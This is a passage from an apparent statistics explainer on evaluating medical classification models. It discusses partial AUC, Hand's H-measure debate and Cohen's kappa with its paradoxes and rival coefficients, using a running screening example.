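One response is to measure only the part of the curve that matters. The partial AUC is the area under the curve between two false positive rates, or the area above a minimum sensitivity. For false positive rates up to 0.10, it is 0.066 for the original model and 0.057 for the rival. The maximum here is 0.10, so the values are easier to interpret after dividing by 0.10, which gives average sensitivities of 0.66 and 0.57. For sensitivities of at least 0.90, the rival does better, with an average specificity of 0.65 against 0.54 for the original.

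The partial AUC is still an average, so it can mislead in the same way as the full area. Suppose a screening programme plans to operate at a false positive rate of 0.40, the highest it can tolerate. The partial AUC up to 0.40 is higher for the original model (0.338) than for the rival (0.332), but the rival has the higher true positive rate at 0.40 itself.

Van Calster and colleagues object to the band itself. Whether a requirement like "at least 90% sensitivity" makes sense depends on how many false alarms it produces, which depends on the specificity and the prevalence. Meeting it may require very different thresholds for different models. They also object that the partial AUC can't be interpreted simply as the probability of ranking a pair correctly, and that it mixes up how well a model separates patients with how useful it is.

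The partial AUC is easiest to defend when an external constraint, such as the number of follow-up scans a hospital can do, sets the limit on the false positive rate. But a hospital that knows its limit exactly can compare the sensitivities at that rate instead.

### Hand's objection

In 2009 the statistician David Hand argued that the AUC has a more basic problem than crossing curves. Even when the curves don't cross, he wrote, the AUC is "fundamentally incoherent" as a measure of how well models classify, because it applies a different standard to each model.

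His argument starts from the costs of errors. Let m be the cost of missing a positive, as a share of the cost of a miss and the cost of a false alarm added together. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, m is 0.9. Correct answers cost nothing. With prevalence p, the average loss per patient at a given threshold is

m × p(1 − t) + (1 − m) × (1 − p)f.

The second premise is that the model's user knows the costs by then and chooses the threshold with the smallest loss. The user therefore flags a patient whenever the probability of the finding, given the score, is at least 1 − m. With m = 0.9, the user flags everyone with a probability of at least 10%.

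Researchers who evaluate a model usually don't know m yet. Hand's third premise is that they should average the smallest loss over the plausible values of m, giving more weight to more plausible values. These weights reflect beliefs about the disease and its treatment, so they must be the same for every model.

The last step is mathematical. Each value of m has its own best threshold, so weights on costs are also weights on thresholds. Suppose that the weight on each threshold is the share of all patients who score there. Write g₊ and g₋ for the densities of the scores among positives and negatives, so that the weight is pg₊ + (1 − p)g₋. At the best threshold for m, a share m of the patients with that score are negative. Multiplying the weight by m therefore leaves (1 − p)g₋, and multiplying it by 1 − m leaves pg₊. The average loss becomes

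p(1 − p) × [the integral of (1 − t)g₋ + the integral of f g₊].

The first integral is the chance that a random positive scores below a random negative. The second is the chance that a random negative scores above a random positive, which is the same thing. Both equal 1 − AUC, so

average loss = 2p(1 − p)(1 − AUC).

Ranking models by AUC is the same as ranking them by an average loss whose cost weights come from each model's own scores. Hand likens this to comparing one person's height in inches with another's in centimetres.

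The two models with equal areas show the problem. Take the common finding. Between thresholds 0.5 and 0.3, the original model has 40 positives and 50 negatives. Lowering the threshold to include them pays off only if a miss is more than 1.25 times as bad as a false alarm. These 90 cases are 9% of all patients, so using the AUC amounts to giving a cost ratio of 1.25 a weight of 9%. The same calculation for each stretch of both curves gives:

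| Stretch of the curve (false positive rate) | Original: cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Original: weight | Rival: cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Rival: weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15% | 0 | 9% |
| 0 to 0.02 | 0.07 | 16% | 0.06 | 17% |
| 0.02 to 0.10 | 0.36 | 15% | 0.32 | 16.5% |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | 1.25 | 9% | 0.56 | 14% |
| 0.20 to 0.40 | 3.3 | 13% | 4 | 12.5% |
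| 0.40 to 1 | 15 | 32% | 30 | 31% |

For the original model, the weights amount to a 54% chance that a miss is worse than a false alarm, compared with 43.5% for the rival. The patients and the disease are the same, so the difference is unjustified.

### The H-measure

Hand's alternative, the H-measure, keeps the first three premises and fixes the weights in advance. His default is the Beta(2,2) distribution, whose density is 6m(1 − m). It is highest when the two errors are equally bad and falls to zero when either of them costs nothing. Let L be the average loss with these weights, and L_max the average loss of a model that can't separate positives from negatives at all. Then

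H = 1 − L/L_max,

which is 0 for a useless model and 1 for a perfect one.

The H-measure and the AUC can rank two models differently. In one example, Hand fitted two simple models to data on bank customers. The second had a higher AUC than the first (0.591 against 0.567) but a lower H (0.035 against 0.038). Both models were poor and the differences are tiny, so the example shows only that the ranking can change.

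In the running example, the two models are practically level on the common finding, with an H of 0.617 for the original and 0.621 for the rival. On the rare finding, H is 0.395 for the original and 0.292 for the rival. H depends on prevalence, which Hand considers necessary because the total loss depends on how many patients are ill. But the large gap on the rare finding also depends on the default weights, which centre on a miss and a false alarm being equally bad. When a finding is rare and a miss is no worse than a false alarm, the best threshold is strict, and the original model is stronger at strict thresholds. In screening, a miss is usually much worse than a false alarm, so the default would favour the wrong model.

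Hand recommends using other weights when researchers know something about how serious each kind of error is, such as Beta(4,2) if misses are more serious, and also reporting the result with the default weights. In their software manual, Anagnostopoulos and Hand later replaced the default with one meant to give a balanced view of how serious the two kinds of error are, even when one class is much larger than the other.

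### The reply

*A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance* (Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri, 2011) accepts Hand's mathematics but rejects his second premise, that users always choose the best threshold for their misclassification costs. Many users have never seen the model's ROC curve, and the threshold that was best on one set of patients may not be best on another.

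They assumed instead that the threshold has nothing to do with the costs. Pick a patient at random, use that patient's score as the threshold, and treat every value of m between 0 and 1 as equally likely. They scale the two costs to add up to 2, so averaging over m makes both errors cost 1 and turns the loss into the ordinary error rate, p(1 − t) + (1 − p)f. Averaging this over the randomly chosen thresholds gives

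expected loss = 2p(1 − p)(1 − AUC) + (p² + (1 − p)²)/2.

The second term depends only on the prevalence, so the model with the higher AUC always has the lower expected loss. The rules for weighting costs and choosing thresholds are now the same for every model, which removes the incoherence.

This interpretation assumes an odd way of using models, in which the threshold is the score of a randomly chosen patient. For the rare finding, that patient is nearly always negative, so the threshold flags about half of the healthy patients on average. Even a perfect model would therefore have an expected loss of 0.4525, compared with 0.460 for the original model. Flach and colleagues are right that real thresholds are often not the best ones, but it doesn't follow that they are random.

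They also criticised the H-measure, which is closely related to an older measure, the area under the cost curve. This curve plots a model's smallest loss against a combination of costs and prevalence. They saw no better reason for the H-measure's Beta(2,2) weights than for equal ones.

Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate measure…*, then restated the objection without referring to misclassification costs. If each model's scores are correct probabilities, how likely a clinic is to use 0.9 as its threshold for acting should not depend on which model produced the scores. But drawing thresholds from a model's own scores makes 0.9 a likely threshold for one model and an unlikely one for another. The objection also applies when the threshold is the score of a random patient, as in Flach and colleagues, because the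 same rule leads people to act at different probabilities for different models.

Hand and Anagnostopoulos conceded that the AUC is coherent when a screening programme can follow up a fixed share of patients. The programme then flags the highest-scoring patients up to that share, whatever their probabilities, so it is reasonable for different models to have different thresholds. Hand had already shown that if every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely, the average sensitivity is p/2 + (1 − p) × AUC, which is 0.905 for the rare finding. But he and Anagnostopoulos doubted that anyone regards following up 5% of patients and following up 95% as equally likely.

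*ROC Curves in Cost Space* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2013) puts the disagreement in more general terms. Which measure gives the average loss depends on how users choose a threshold based on costs. If they always choose the best threshold, the average loss is the area under the cost curve or a related measure, such as H. If they treat the scores as true probabilities, it is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome. If they set the share of patients they flag equal to m, it is a linear function of the AUC.

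This last rule makes the AUC coherent, but few hospitals would follow it. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the rule flags 90% of patients, even when only 5% have the finding. The original model's best threshold would be 0.5, which flags 13.6% of patients.

The dispute therefore depends on whether the people who use a model set its threshold according to the costs. If they do, even roughly, Hand's objection holds, and the AUC is a poor estimate of the harm the model's errors will do. The objection does not affect the AUC's meaning as the probability of ranking a positive above a negative, which Flach and colleagues point out is the same for every model. The guidance by Van Calster and colleagues uses the AUC in this sense. The published version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), still lists the AUC as essential to report,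 together with a check of calibration, a plot of the predicted probabilities in each group, and a separate measure of clinical usefulness that takes costs into account.

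## Cohen's kappa and the correction for chance

Accuracy is the share of cases on which a model and the gold standard agree, and for a rare finding it can be high just because both are nearly always negative. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for the agreement that chance would produce. Jacob Cohen introduced it in 1960 for a different situation, in which two raters, such as psychiatrists, sort the same patients into the same categories and neither counts as the authority. *Beyond kappa* (Banerjee, 1999) explains that researchers had until then mostly reported the raw share of agreement. That share includes matches that would occur even if the raters had no tendency to classify the same patients alike.

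### The formula

Cohen's correction is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is the share of cases on which the two raters would be expected to agree if they kept their overall rates of positives but classified the cases independently. With prevalence p and flagged rate q, both would label a share pq of the cases positive and a share (1 − p)(1 − q) negative, so chance agreement is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

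For the rare finding at threshold 0.5, p is 0.05 and q is 0.136. Out of 1,000 cases:

| | Observed | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 41 | 6.8 |
| Both negative | 855 | 820.8 |
| Only the model positive | 95 | 129.2 |
| Only the gold standard positive | 9 | 43.2 |

Observed agreement is 0.896 and chance agreement is 0.828, so kappa is (0.896 − 0.828)/(1 − 0.828), or 0.40. Per 1,000 cases, 172.4 agreements are possible beyond those expected by chance, and the model achieves 68.4 of them. For the common finding, observed agreement is lower (0.86), but kappa is higher (0.72) because chance agreement is only 0.50.

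Kappa is 1 when the model and the gold standard agree on every case, 0 when they agree exactly as often as would be expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that. A model that never flags the rare finding agrees with the gold standard on 95% of cases, but chance agreement is also 95%, so its kappa is 0.

The formula stays the same with more than two categories. Chance agreement is the product of the two raters' rates for each category, summed over all categories.

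### Weighted kappa for ordered grades

Ordinary kappa counts every disagreement as equally bad. This makes little sense when the categories are grades of severity, because confusing "mild" with "moderate" is a smaller error than confusing "none" with "severe". In 1968 Cohen added a weighted version in which larger disagreements carry larger penalties:

weighted κ = 1 − (total penalty observed)/(total penalty expected by chance).

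Linear weights set the penalty equal to the number of grades between the two ratings, and quadratic weights use the square of that number.

A data set in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977) shows how much the choice matters. Two neurologists, one from New Orleans and one from Winnipeg, reviewed the records of 69 patients and classified multiple sclerosis as certain, probable, possible, or doubtful to absent. They chose the same grade for fewer than half of the patients, but most of their disagreements were small.

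| Grades apart | Patients | Expected by chance | Linear penalty | Quadratic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 | 17.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 31 | 27.4 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 18.3 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 5.4 | 3 | 9 |

Unweighted kappa is 0.30. With linear weights, the observed penalties add up to 42 and the expected ones to 80.3, so kappa is 0.48. With quadratic weights, the totals are 56 and 149.6, so kappa is 0.63. Landis and Koch also considered weights that treat neighbouring grades as full agreement, which give a kappa of 0.79. A weighted kappa means little unless the researchers say which weights they used, and ideally they should choose the weights before seeing the data.

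Merging grades also changes kappa. *Beyond kappa* (Casagrande, Fabris and Girometti, 2020) compared hand-held ultrasound with an automated scanner on 186 breast findings, graded on a five-point scale of suspicion. The two methods disagreed on 23 findings, for a kappa of 0.82. Merging the grades into two groups, significant and not significant, reduced the disagreements to four and raised kappa to 0.94. If a model only has to decide whether a patient needs a biopsy, the two-group kappa is the relevant one.

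With only two categories there are no near misses, so linear and quadratic weights make no difference.

### What "chance" means here

Cohen's baseline describes two raters who guess on every case, each saying "yes" at a fixed rate. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* criticises the baseline because raters don't read X-rays this way. If two experts put most cases in the same category because they correctly see that most cases belong there, kappa still counts the agreement expected from their rates as chance. In the running example, the model and the gold standard agree on 855 negatives, and Cohen's baseline attributes 820.8 of these to chance, even though someone guessing without having seen the patients wouldn't know that "no" is usually the right answer.

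Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, treat independence as a benchmark, which doesn't require anyone to guess. On this reading, kappa measures how much better two sets of labels match than their overall rates alone would predict. Identifying which patients have a finding therefore raises kappa, but merely knowing that the finding is rare does not. This seems the better way to understand kappa, although it makes the term "chance agreement" slightly misleading.

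Chance agreement can also be calculated in other ways. Scott's pi, introduced five years before kappa, assumes that both raters have the same underlying rate of positives and estimates it by averaging their two rates. Cohen's kappa uses a separate rate for each rater. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that this is the only difference between the two formulas.

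### When one side is the truth

It is reasonable to treat both rates alike when comparing two psychiatrists, since either may be diagnosing too often. But when a model is compared with a gold standard, the prevalence comes from the patients in the test set, while the flagged rate depends on the model and the threshold chosen for it.

Kappa does not reflect this difference. The model misses 9 of 50 patients and raises 95 false alarms. If its classifications and the gold standard were swapped, the table would describe a model that misses 95 of 136 patients and raises 9 false alarms. Kappa is 0.40 in both cases, though few hospitals would consider the two models equally good.

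*The Problem with Kappa* (Powers, 2012) concludes that symmetric coefficients designed for raters are unsuitable for classifiers. Powers prefers sensitivity minus the false positive rate, which Peirce had used on the tornado forecasts. He calls it informedness, and medical researchers usually call it Youden's J.

To compare the coefficients, Powers constructed data in which a classifier labels a certain share of the cases correctly and the rest at random. In one example, 80% of the cases are positive. The classifier labels 15% of the cases correctly and each of the others at random, with a 20% chance of "positive". Its sensitivity is 0.32 and its false positive rate is 0.17, so J is 0.15, which equals the share of cases not labeled at random. Kappa is only 0.08, and Scott's pi is −0.17. If the chance of a random "positive" is 80%, matching the prevalence, all three coefficients are 0.15.

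The test favours J by construction. A guesser who says "positive" equally often for positives and negatives adds the same amount to the sensitivity and to the false positive rate, so subtracting the false positive rate from the sensitivity always leaves the share of known answers. A real model's answers don't divide so neatly into known answers and guesses. J also doesn't measure how often a flag is correct. It is 0.72 for both findings in the running example, although most flags are wrong for the rare finding and right for the common one.

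Powers is right that nothing justifies treating the model's and the experts' labels alike when the experts' are the truth. Kappa can still be useful for classifiers, because it is reasonable to ask how closely the two sets of labels match. But kappa doesn't show which kind of error the model makes, so it needs the two-by-two table or the sensitivity and false positive rate beside it.

### Unequal rates put a ceiling on kappa

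Two raters can agree on every case only if they have the same rate of positives. If the rates differ by d, they must disagree on at least a share d of the cases, so observed agreement is at most 1 − d. Putting this into the formula gives

highest possible κ = 1 − d/(1 − chance agreement).

The ceiling is highest when chance agreement is as low as possible. For a given d, this happens when the two rates lie equally far on either side of one half, where chance agreement is (1 − d²)/2. Therefore, whatever the prevalence,

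κ ≤ (1 − d)²/(1 + d²).

If the rates differ by 10 percentage points, kappa cannot exceed 0.80. The limit falls to 0.62 for a difference of 20 points and to 0.45 for 30 points.

For rare findings, the highest possible kappa is much lower than this general limit. In the running example, the rates are 5% and 13.6%, so d is 0.086 and the general limit is 0.83. But chance agreement at these rates is 0.828, so the highest possible kappa is 1 − 0.086/0.172, or 0.50. Even if the model caught all 50 patients, 86 of its 136 flags would still be wrong.

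Some researchers report this ceiling next to kappa to show how much of the disagreement comes from the raters' different rates. This is informative for two peers, who may recognise the same signs but differ in how willing they are to say "yes". A low ceiling is a weaker justification for a model's low kappa, because flagging 136 patients when 50 have the finding is itself an error. A different threshold can often correct this error by changing the proportion of patients flagged, which also changes kappa and the ceiling.

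### The two paradoxes

In 1990 the researchers Feinstein and Cicchetti described two ways in which kappa seems to misbehave. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, illustrate both with invented tables of 100 cases:

| Both yes | Only first rater yes | Only second rater yes | Both no | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
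| 40 | 9 | 6 | 45 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 80 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| 45 | 15 | 25 | 15 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| 25 | 35 | 5 | 35 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.26 |

The top two rows show the prevalence paradox. The raters agree on 85% of the cases in both, but kappa falls from 0.70 to 0.32 when most cases belong to one category. The bottom two rows show the bias paradox. Agreement is 60% in both, but kappa is twice as high when the raters say "yes" at very different rates (60% and 30%) as when their rates are similar (60% and 70%).

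Byrt and colleagues proposed two indices in 1993 that help to explain this. The prevalence index (PI) is the share of cases that both raters call positive minus the share that both call negative. The bias index (BI) is the difference between the two raters' rates of positives. A little algebra then gives

chance agreement = (1 + PI² − BI²)/2.

For the same observed agreement, a lopsided mix of cases lowers kappa by raising chance agreement, and a difference between the raters' rates raises kappa by lowering chance agreement. The second effect, the bias paradox, is compatible with kappa's ceiling falling as the rates move apart, because the paradox compares tables with the same observed agreement. In practice, raters whose rates differ more usually also agree less.

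When a model is compared with a gold standard, the bias paradox can be desirable. Suppose a rival model also makes 104 errors on the rare finding, but finds only 10 of the 50 patients and raises 64 false alarms. Its accuracy is also 0.896. Its flagged rate of 7.4% is closer to the prevalence, so its bias index is smaller, but its kappa is only 0.11, compared with 0.40 for the original model. When two models make the same number of errors on the same test set, the one that flags more cases must have found more of the positives, and for a rare finding it also has the higher kappa.

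### Eighty-eight per cent agreement, kappa 0.18

Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, reanalysed a case of the prevalence paradox. Two veterinary eye specialists examined 60 dogs for abnormalities of the angle between the iris and the cornea, and the researchers reduced their grades to a verdict on whether each dog should breed. For the left eyes, both examiners said "yes" to 52 and "no" to one, and disagreed on seven. They agreed on 88% of the eyes but would have agreed on 86% by chance, so kappa was only 0.18. Given how often each examiner said "yes", the highest possible kappa was 0.41.

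Kowalska and colleagues then changed the data to 27 joint "yes" verdicts and 26 joint "no" verdicts, leaving the seven disagreements as they were. Agreement was still 88%, but kappa rose to 0.77.

For the right eyes, the real data gave a kappa of 0.91. The examiners disagreed on only one of 58 eyes and agreed on six "no" verdicts. Most of these eyes passed too, so prevalence is not the main reason for the high kappa.

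The data don't support treating 0.77 as the examiners' true level of agreement, hidden by the shortage of bad eyes. Of the eight left eyes that at least one examiner rejected, both rejected only one. In the balanced version, both reject 26 of 33 such eyes. Kowalska and colleagues kept the number of disagreements fixed to isolate the effect of prevalence, which is legitimate, but doing so also assumes that the examiners are better at recognising bad eyes than they had shown.

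The evidence about that skill from the left eyes depends almost entirely on one eye. If both examiners had passed the only eye they both rejected, agreement would still be 88%, but kappa would be −0.03. If they had both rejected one more eye instead of passing it, kappa would be 0.31.

### Why a low kappa may be right

Vach and Gerke think critics have exaggerated the paradoxes, because any sensible measure has to take prevalence into account. If two raters each say "yes" to 90% of the cases, they can disagree on at most 20% of them, so 80% agreement is the worst possible result. If each says "yes" to half the cases, they could disagree on all of them, and 80% agreement is a good result. Independent raters would agree on 82% of the cases in the first situation and 50% in the second.

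When almost all cases in a sample belong to one category, a low kappa therefore means that the data contain little evidence that the raters can tell the categories apart, even if raw agreement is high. The raters may still be able to, and a sample with more cases of the rarer category might show it.

This defence works well for the left eyes, where observed agreement barely exceeded chance, but less well for the running example. The model in that example detects both findings equally well, and the rare finding's 50 positives are decent evidence of this. Kappa still falls from 0.72 to 0.40 for the rare finding because false alarms outnumber true positives by more than two to one, so the two sets of positive labels really do match less well. A low kappa can therefore come from weak discrimination or from a rare finding, and readers can't tell which from kappa alone.

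### Rival coefficients

Several statisticians have tried to remove the paradoxes by changing the formula. Most of their coefficients keep the structure of Cohen's formula and change only the term for chance agreement. In the table below, m is the average of p and q. The last column is for the model that never flags anyone.

| Coefficient | Chance agreement | Common finding | Rare finding | Rare finding, never flagging |
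|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Scott's pi | m² + (1 − m)² | 0.72 | 0.38 | −0.03 |
| Prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa | 1/2 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 2m(1 − m) | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Matthews correlation | (different structure) | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0 by convention |

The coefficients are equal to two decimal places for the common finding but range from 0.38 to 0.87 for the rare one. A researcher who picks the coefficient after seeing the results can therefore make agreement on the rare finding look much higher or lower.

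The Matthews correlation is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of labels, coded as 0 and 1:

(TP × TN − FP × FN)/√[(TP + FN)(FP + TN)(TP + FP)(TN + FN)].

The Matthews correlation is closely related to kappa. In the running example, the model and the gold standard share 34.2 more positives than chance predicts (41 instead of 6.8). Kappa divides this surplus by 86.2, which is half the number of disagreements expected by chance. Youden's J divides it by 1,000 × p(1 − p), or 47.5, which gives 0.72. Markedness, Powers's term for the positive predictive value plus the negative predictive value minus 1, divides it by 1,000 × q(1 − q), or 117.5, which gives 0.29. The Matthews correlation is the geometric mean of J and markedness, √(0.72 × 0.29), or 0.46. It is undefined for a model that never flags anyone, because the formula gives 0/0, but software usually reports 0.

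The prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa, which Byrt and colleagues introduced in 1993, always sets chance agreement to one half, so it equals 2 × accuracy − 1. It therefore ranks models in the same order as accuracy and has all the same problems. For example, it is higher for the model that never flags anyone (0.90) than for the one that finds 41 of 50 patients (0.79).

Gwet's AC1 has a more elaborate justification. The statistician Kilem Gwet assumed that raters are certain about some cases and toss a coin for the others. Nobody can observe how often they toss a coin, so he estimated it from the balance of the ratings. The estimate is 100% if half the ratings are positive and close to zero if nearly all ratings are the same. Half of the coin tosses lead to agreement, so the expected chance agreement is 2m(1 − m).

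The idea that experts guess only on hard cases is more realistic than Cohen's baseline, but the estimate of how often they guess is weak. A finding can be both rare and hard to recognise, and then raters may be unsure about many cases even though most of their ratings are negative. Vach and Gerke also note that 2m(1 − m) is the share of cases on which two independent raters with the same rate would *disagree*. As a finding becomes rarer, this share shrinks towards zero, so AC1 subtracts less even as agreement becomes easier to reach. In their example of two raters who each say "yes" to 90 of 100 cases and agree as little as possible, kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76.

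Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, recommend AC1 as the safer choice in general. Three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials, and one question was whether each trial had randomised individuals or whole communities. On this question, agreement was 84%, kappa was 0.04 and AC1 was 0.88. They consider the AC1 value much more plausible. But one evaluator put no trials in the "community" category, while the others put four and six there, so there was no trial that all three recognised as randomising communities.

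On a second question, the type of trial design, kappa was 0.23 and AC1 was 0.78. Zec and colleagues say that the evaluators lacked the expertise to recognise the less common designs. If so, the low kappa reflected a real problem that a reader who saw only the AC1 would have missed.

Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend another coefficient, Bangdiwala's B, because it stays close to the observed agreement when prevalence is extreme. B is the sum of the two squared agreement counts divided by the sum of the products of the matching row and column totals. On the rare finding, B is 0.89 for the model and 0.95 for never flagging anyone, so it fails the same test.

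All three coefficients that avoid the prevalence paradox do so by giving a high score for agreement on the common category. Anyone who wants that can report the raw agreement, which is easier to understand and isn't presented as corrected for chance.

It is better to report agreement separately for positives and negatives, as Cicchetti and Feinstein proposed in their second 1990 paper. Positive agreement is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), which machine-learning researchers call the F1 score, and negative agreement is 2TN/(2TN + FP + FN). For the rare finding, positive agreement is 0.44 and negative agreement is 0.94. For the model that never flags anyone, they are 0 and 0.97. For the dogs' left eyes, agreement was 94% on "yes" and only 22% on "no".

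### Should kappa compare classifiers at all?

Delgado and Tibau (2019) make the strongest claim against kappa in this setting. In *Why Cohen's Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification*, they argue that a worse classifier can get a higher kappa, and they recommend the Matthews correlation instead.

Kappa and the Matthews correlation are equal when a model produces as many false positives as false negatives. Otherwise kappa is closer to zero. Delgado and Tibau show how the two can diverge by holding three of the four counts fixed and increasing the fourth. A classifier with one true positive, one false positive, one true negative and four false negatives has a kappa of −0.21 and a Matthews correlation of −0.30. With 100 false negatives, the Matthews correlation falls to −0.49, as it should, but kappa rises to −0.02. Delgado and Tibau find the same pattern in tables with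 three or more classes.

The mathematics is correct, but the reversals all occur where kappa is below zero, for classifiers that do worse than chance. They can't occur in a two-by-two table while kappa is positive. Kappa equals

2(TP × TN − FP × FN)/[(TP + FN)(FN + TN) + (TP + FP)(FP + TN)],

and each additional false negative increases the denominator and never increases the numerator. As long as the numerator is positive, kappa must fall.

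The construction also changes the test set, because adding false negatives without removing true positives means adding positive patients, all of whom the classifier misses. Researchers who compare two models normally test both on the same patients, so each additional false negative means one fewer true positive. On a fixed set of patients, kappa always rises with sensitivity and falls as the false positive rate rises, even when kappa is negative. A model that is better on one rate and no worse on the other therefore can't get a lower kappa.

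Kappa and the Matthews correlation can still rank two models differently when one has the higher sensitivity and the other the lower false positive rate. Suppose a cautious model finds 20 of the 50 patients with the rare finding and raises 19 false alarms. Its kappa is 0.42, slightly above the original model's 0.40, while its Matthews correlation is 0.43, slightly below the original's 0.46. Neither ranking is wrong in itself, because which model is better depends on whether finding 21 more patients is worth 76 more false alarms, and neither coefficient contains that information.

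Delgado and Tibau's result is therefore a good reason not to interpret differences between negative kappas, but it hardly justifies abandoning kappa for ordinary comparisons on a shared test set. Kappa's symmetry, which Powers objects to, is a more serious limitation, and the Matthews correlation shares it.

### "Fair", "moderate", "substantial"

To describe the kappas in their multiple sclerosis example, Landis and Koch divided the range into six grades: poor (below 0), slight (0 to 0.20), fair (0.21 to 0.40), moderate (0.41 to 0.60), substantial (0.61 to 0.80) and almost perfect (0.81 to 1). They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing that one example.

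Other researchers adopted them anyway. The systematic review *Interobserver variability studies in diagnostic imaging* found that most studies in its field interpret kappa with this scale. The statistician Douglas Altman published a slightly adapted version in 1991, and a third scale comes from a textbook by Fleiss. The kappa of 0.18 for the dogs' left eyes counts as "slight" agreement on Landis and Koch's scale but "poor" agreement on the other two.

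Prevalence is a much bigger problem than the wording. The next table shows how the results for the model in the running example change as the finding becomes rarer, if sensitivity stays at 0.82 and the false positive rate at 0.10.

| Prevalence | Flagged rate | Kappa | Grade | Highest possible kappa at these rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46.0% | 0.72 | substantial | 0.92 |
| 20% | 24.4% | 0.67 | substantial | 0.87 |
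| 10% | 17.2% | 0.55 | moderate | 0.70 |
| 5% | 13.6% | 0.40 | fair | 0.50 |
| 1% | 10.7% | 0.12 | slight | 0.16 |

The same model's kappa falls into four of the six grades, depending on prevalence. At a prevalence of 1%, a model that flags this share of patients would be graded "slight" at best, even if it caught everyone with the finding. A researcher who sees "slight" for one finding and "substantial" for another may conclude that the model needs more training on the first, when the findings differ only in prevalence.

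The grades also depend on the analyst's choices, such as how to weight disagreements. For the 69 patients in New Orleans, the neurologists' agreement is "fair" without weights, "moderate" with linear weights and "substantial" with quadratic ones.

*Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a chapter from a medical statistics text, says that the level of agreement needed depends on the purpose of the assessment. Comparing a model's kappa with the kappa between experts on the same cases is more useful than comparing it with any fixed scale, because prevalence then affects both figures.

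Some researchers have applied the labels to other coefficients. Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013) used them for AC1 in *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, a study of personality disorders that Gwet co-authored, and many others followed. Vach and Gerke object that AC1 is usually higher than kappa for the same data, often much higher. The radiology review *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* also calls the practice inappropriate. The model that never flags anyone has an AC1 of 0.95, so its agreement with the gold standard would be labelled "almost perfect".

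## Kappa at every threshold and its link to the ROC curve

Cohen's kappa is calculated at a single threshold and usually changes with the threshold. A kappa curve plots kappa at every threshold, against either the threshold itself or the corresponding false positive rate. It requires no data beyond the ROC curve and the prevalence, which together determine kappa at every point.

### From an ROC point to a kappa

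Kappa's numerator is observed agreement minus chance agreement. The model and the gold standard both call a share pt of the cases positive, and chance would produce a share pq. Since q = pt + (1 − p)f, the difference is

pt − pq = p(1 − p)(t − f).

The agreements on negatives exceed chance by the same amount, so the numerator is twice this. The denominator, one minus chance agreement, is the disagreement that chance would produce. It consists of p(1 − q) from positives that the model doesn't flag and q(1 − p) from negatives that it does. Therefore

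κ = 2p(1 − p)(t − f)/[p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)].

For the rare finding at threshold 0.5, this is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.72/0.1724, or 0.40, the same as the result from the counts. Kaymak, Ben-David and Potharst (2010) derived an equivalent formula in *AUK*. A reader can use the formula to convert any published sensitivity and false positive rate into a kappa for a different prevalence, provided the case mix is similar.

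The term t − f is Youden's J. At a prevalence of one half, 2p(1 − p) and the denominator both equal one half, so kappa equals J. Lovell, Capra and colleagues (2022) reach the same result in *Never Mind the Metrics* by constructing a "balanced" version of kappa, which equals J. Kappa also equals J when the flagged rate equals the prevalence, because the denominator is then 2p(1 − p). For a rare finding, a better-than-chance model has a kappa above J if it flags fewer cases than there are positives, and below J if it flags more.

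*A deep network DeepOpacityNet for detection of cataracts from color fundus photographs* compares a model with three ophthalmologists on 100 photographs of the back of the eye. The model's sensitivity and specificity average 0.75, so its J is 0.50, and its kappa is also 0.50. The ophthalmologists' averages are 0.67, 0.63 and 0.62, so their J values are 0.34, 0.26 and 0.24, the same as their kappas. A test set with equal numbers of positives and negatives would produce this match. If the model's sensitivity and specificity were each 0.75, its kappa would be only 0.16 in a population where 5% of people have cataracts.

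*Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) plots kappa against prevalence for six models, and the curves are arch-shaped, with lower values towards both extremes. In the formula, the factor 2p(1 − p) shrinks to zero as prevalence approaches 0 or 1, while the denominator approaches the false positive rate at 0 and the share of missed positives at 1. Kappa therefore shrinks to zero at both extremes, unless the model produces no false positives (at 0) or misses no positives (at 1).

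### One ROC curve, two kappa curves

The rare and the common finding in the running example have the same ROC curve, but the formula gives them different kappas:

| Threshold | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Kappa, common finding | Kappa, rare finding | Flagged per 1,000, rare finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 15 |
| 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 49 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 136 |
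| 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 235 |
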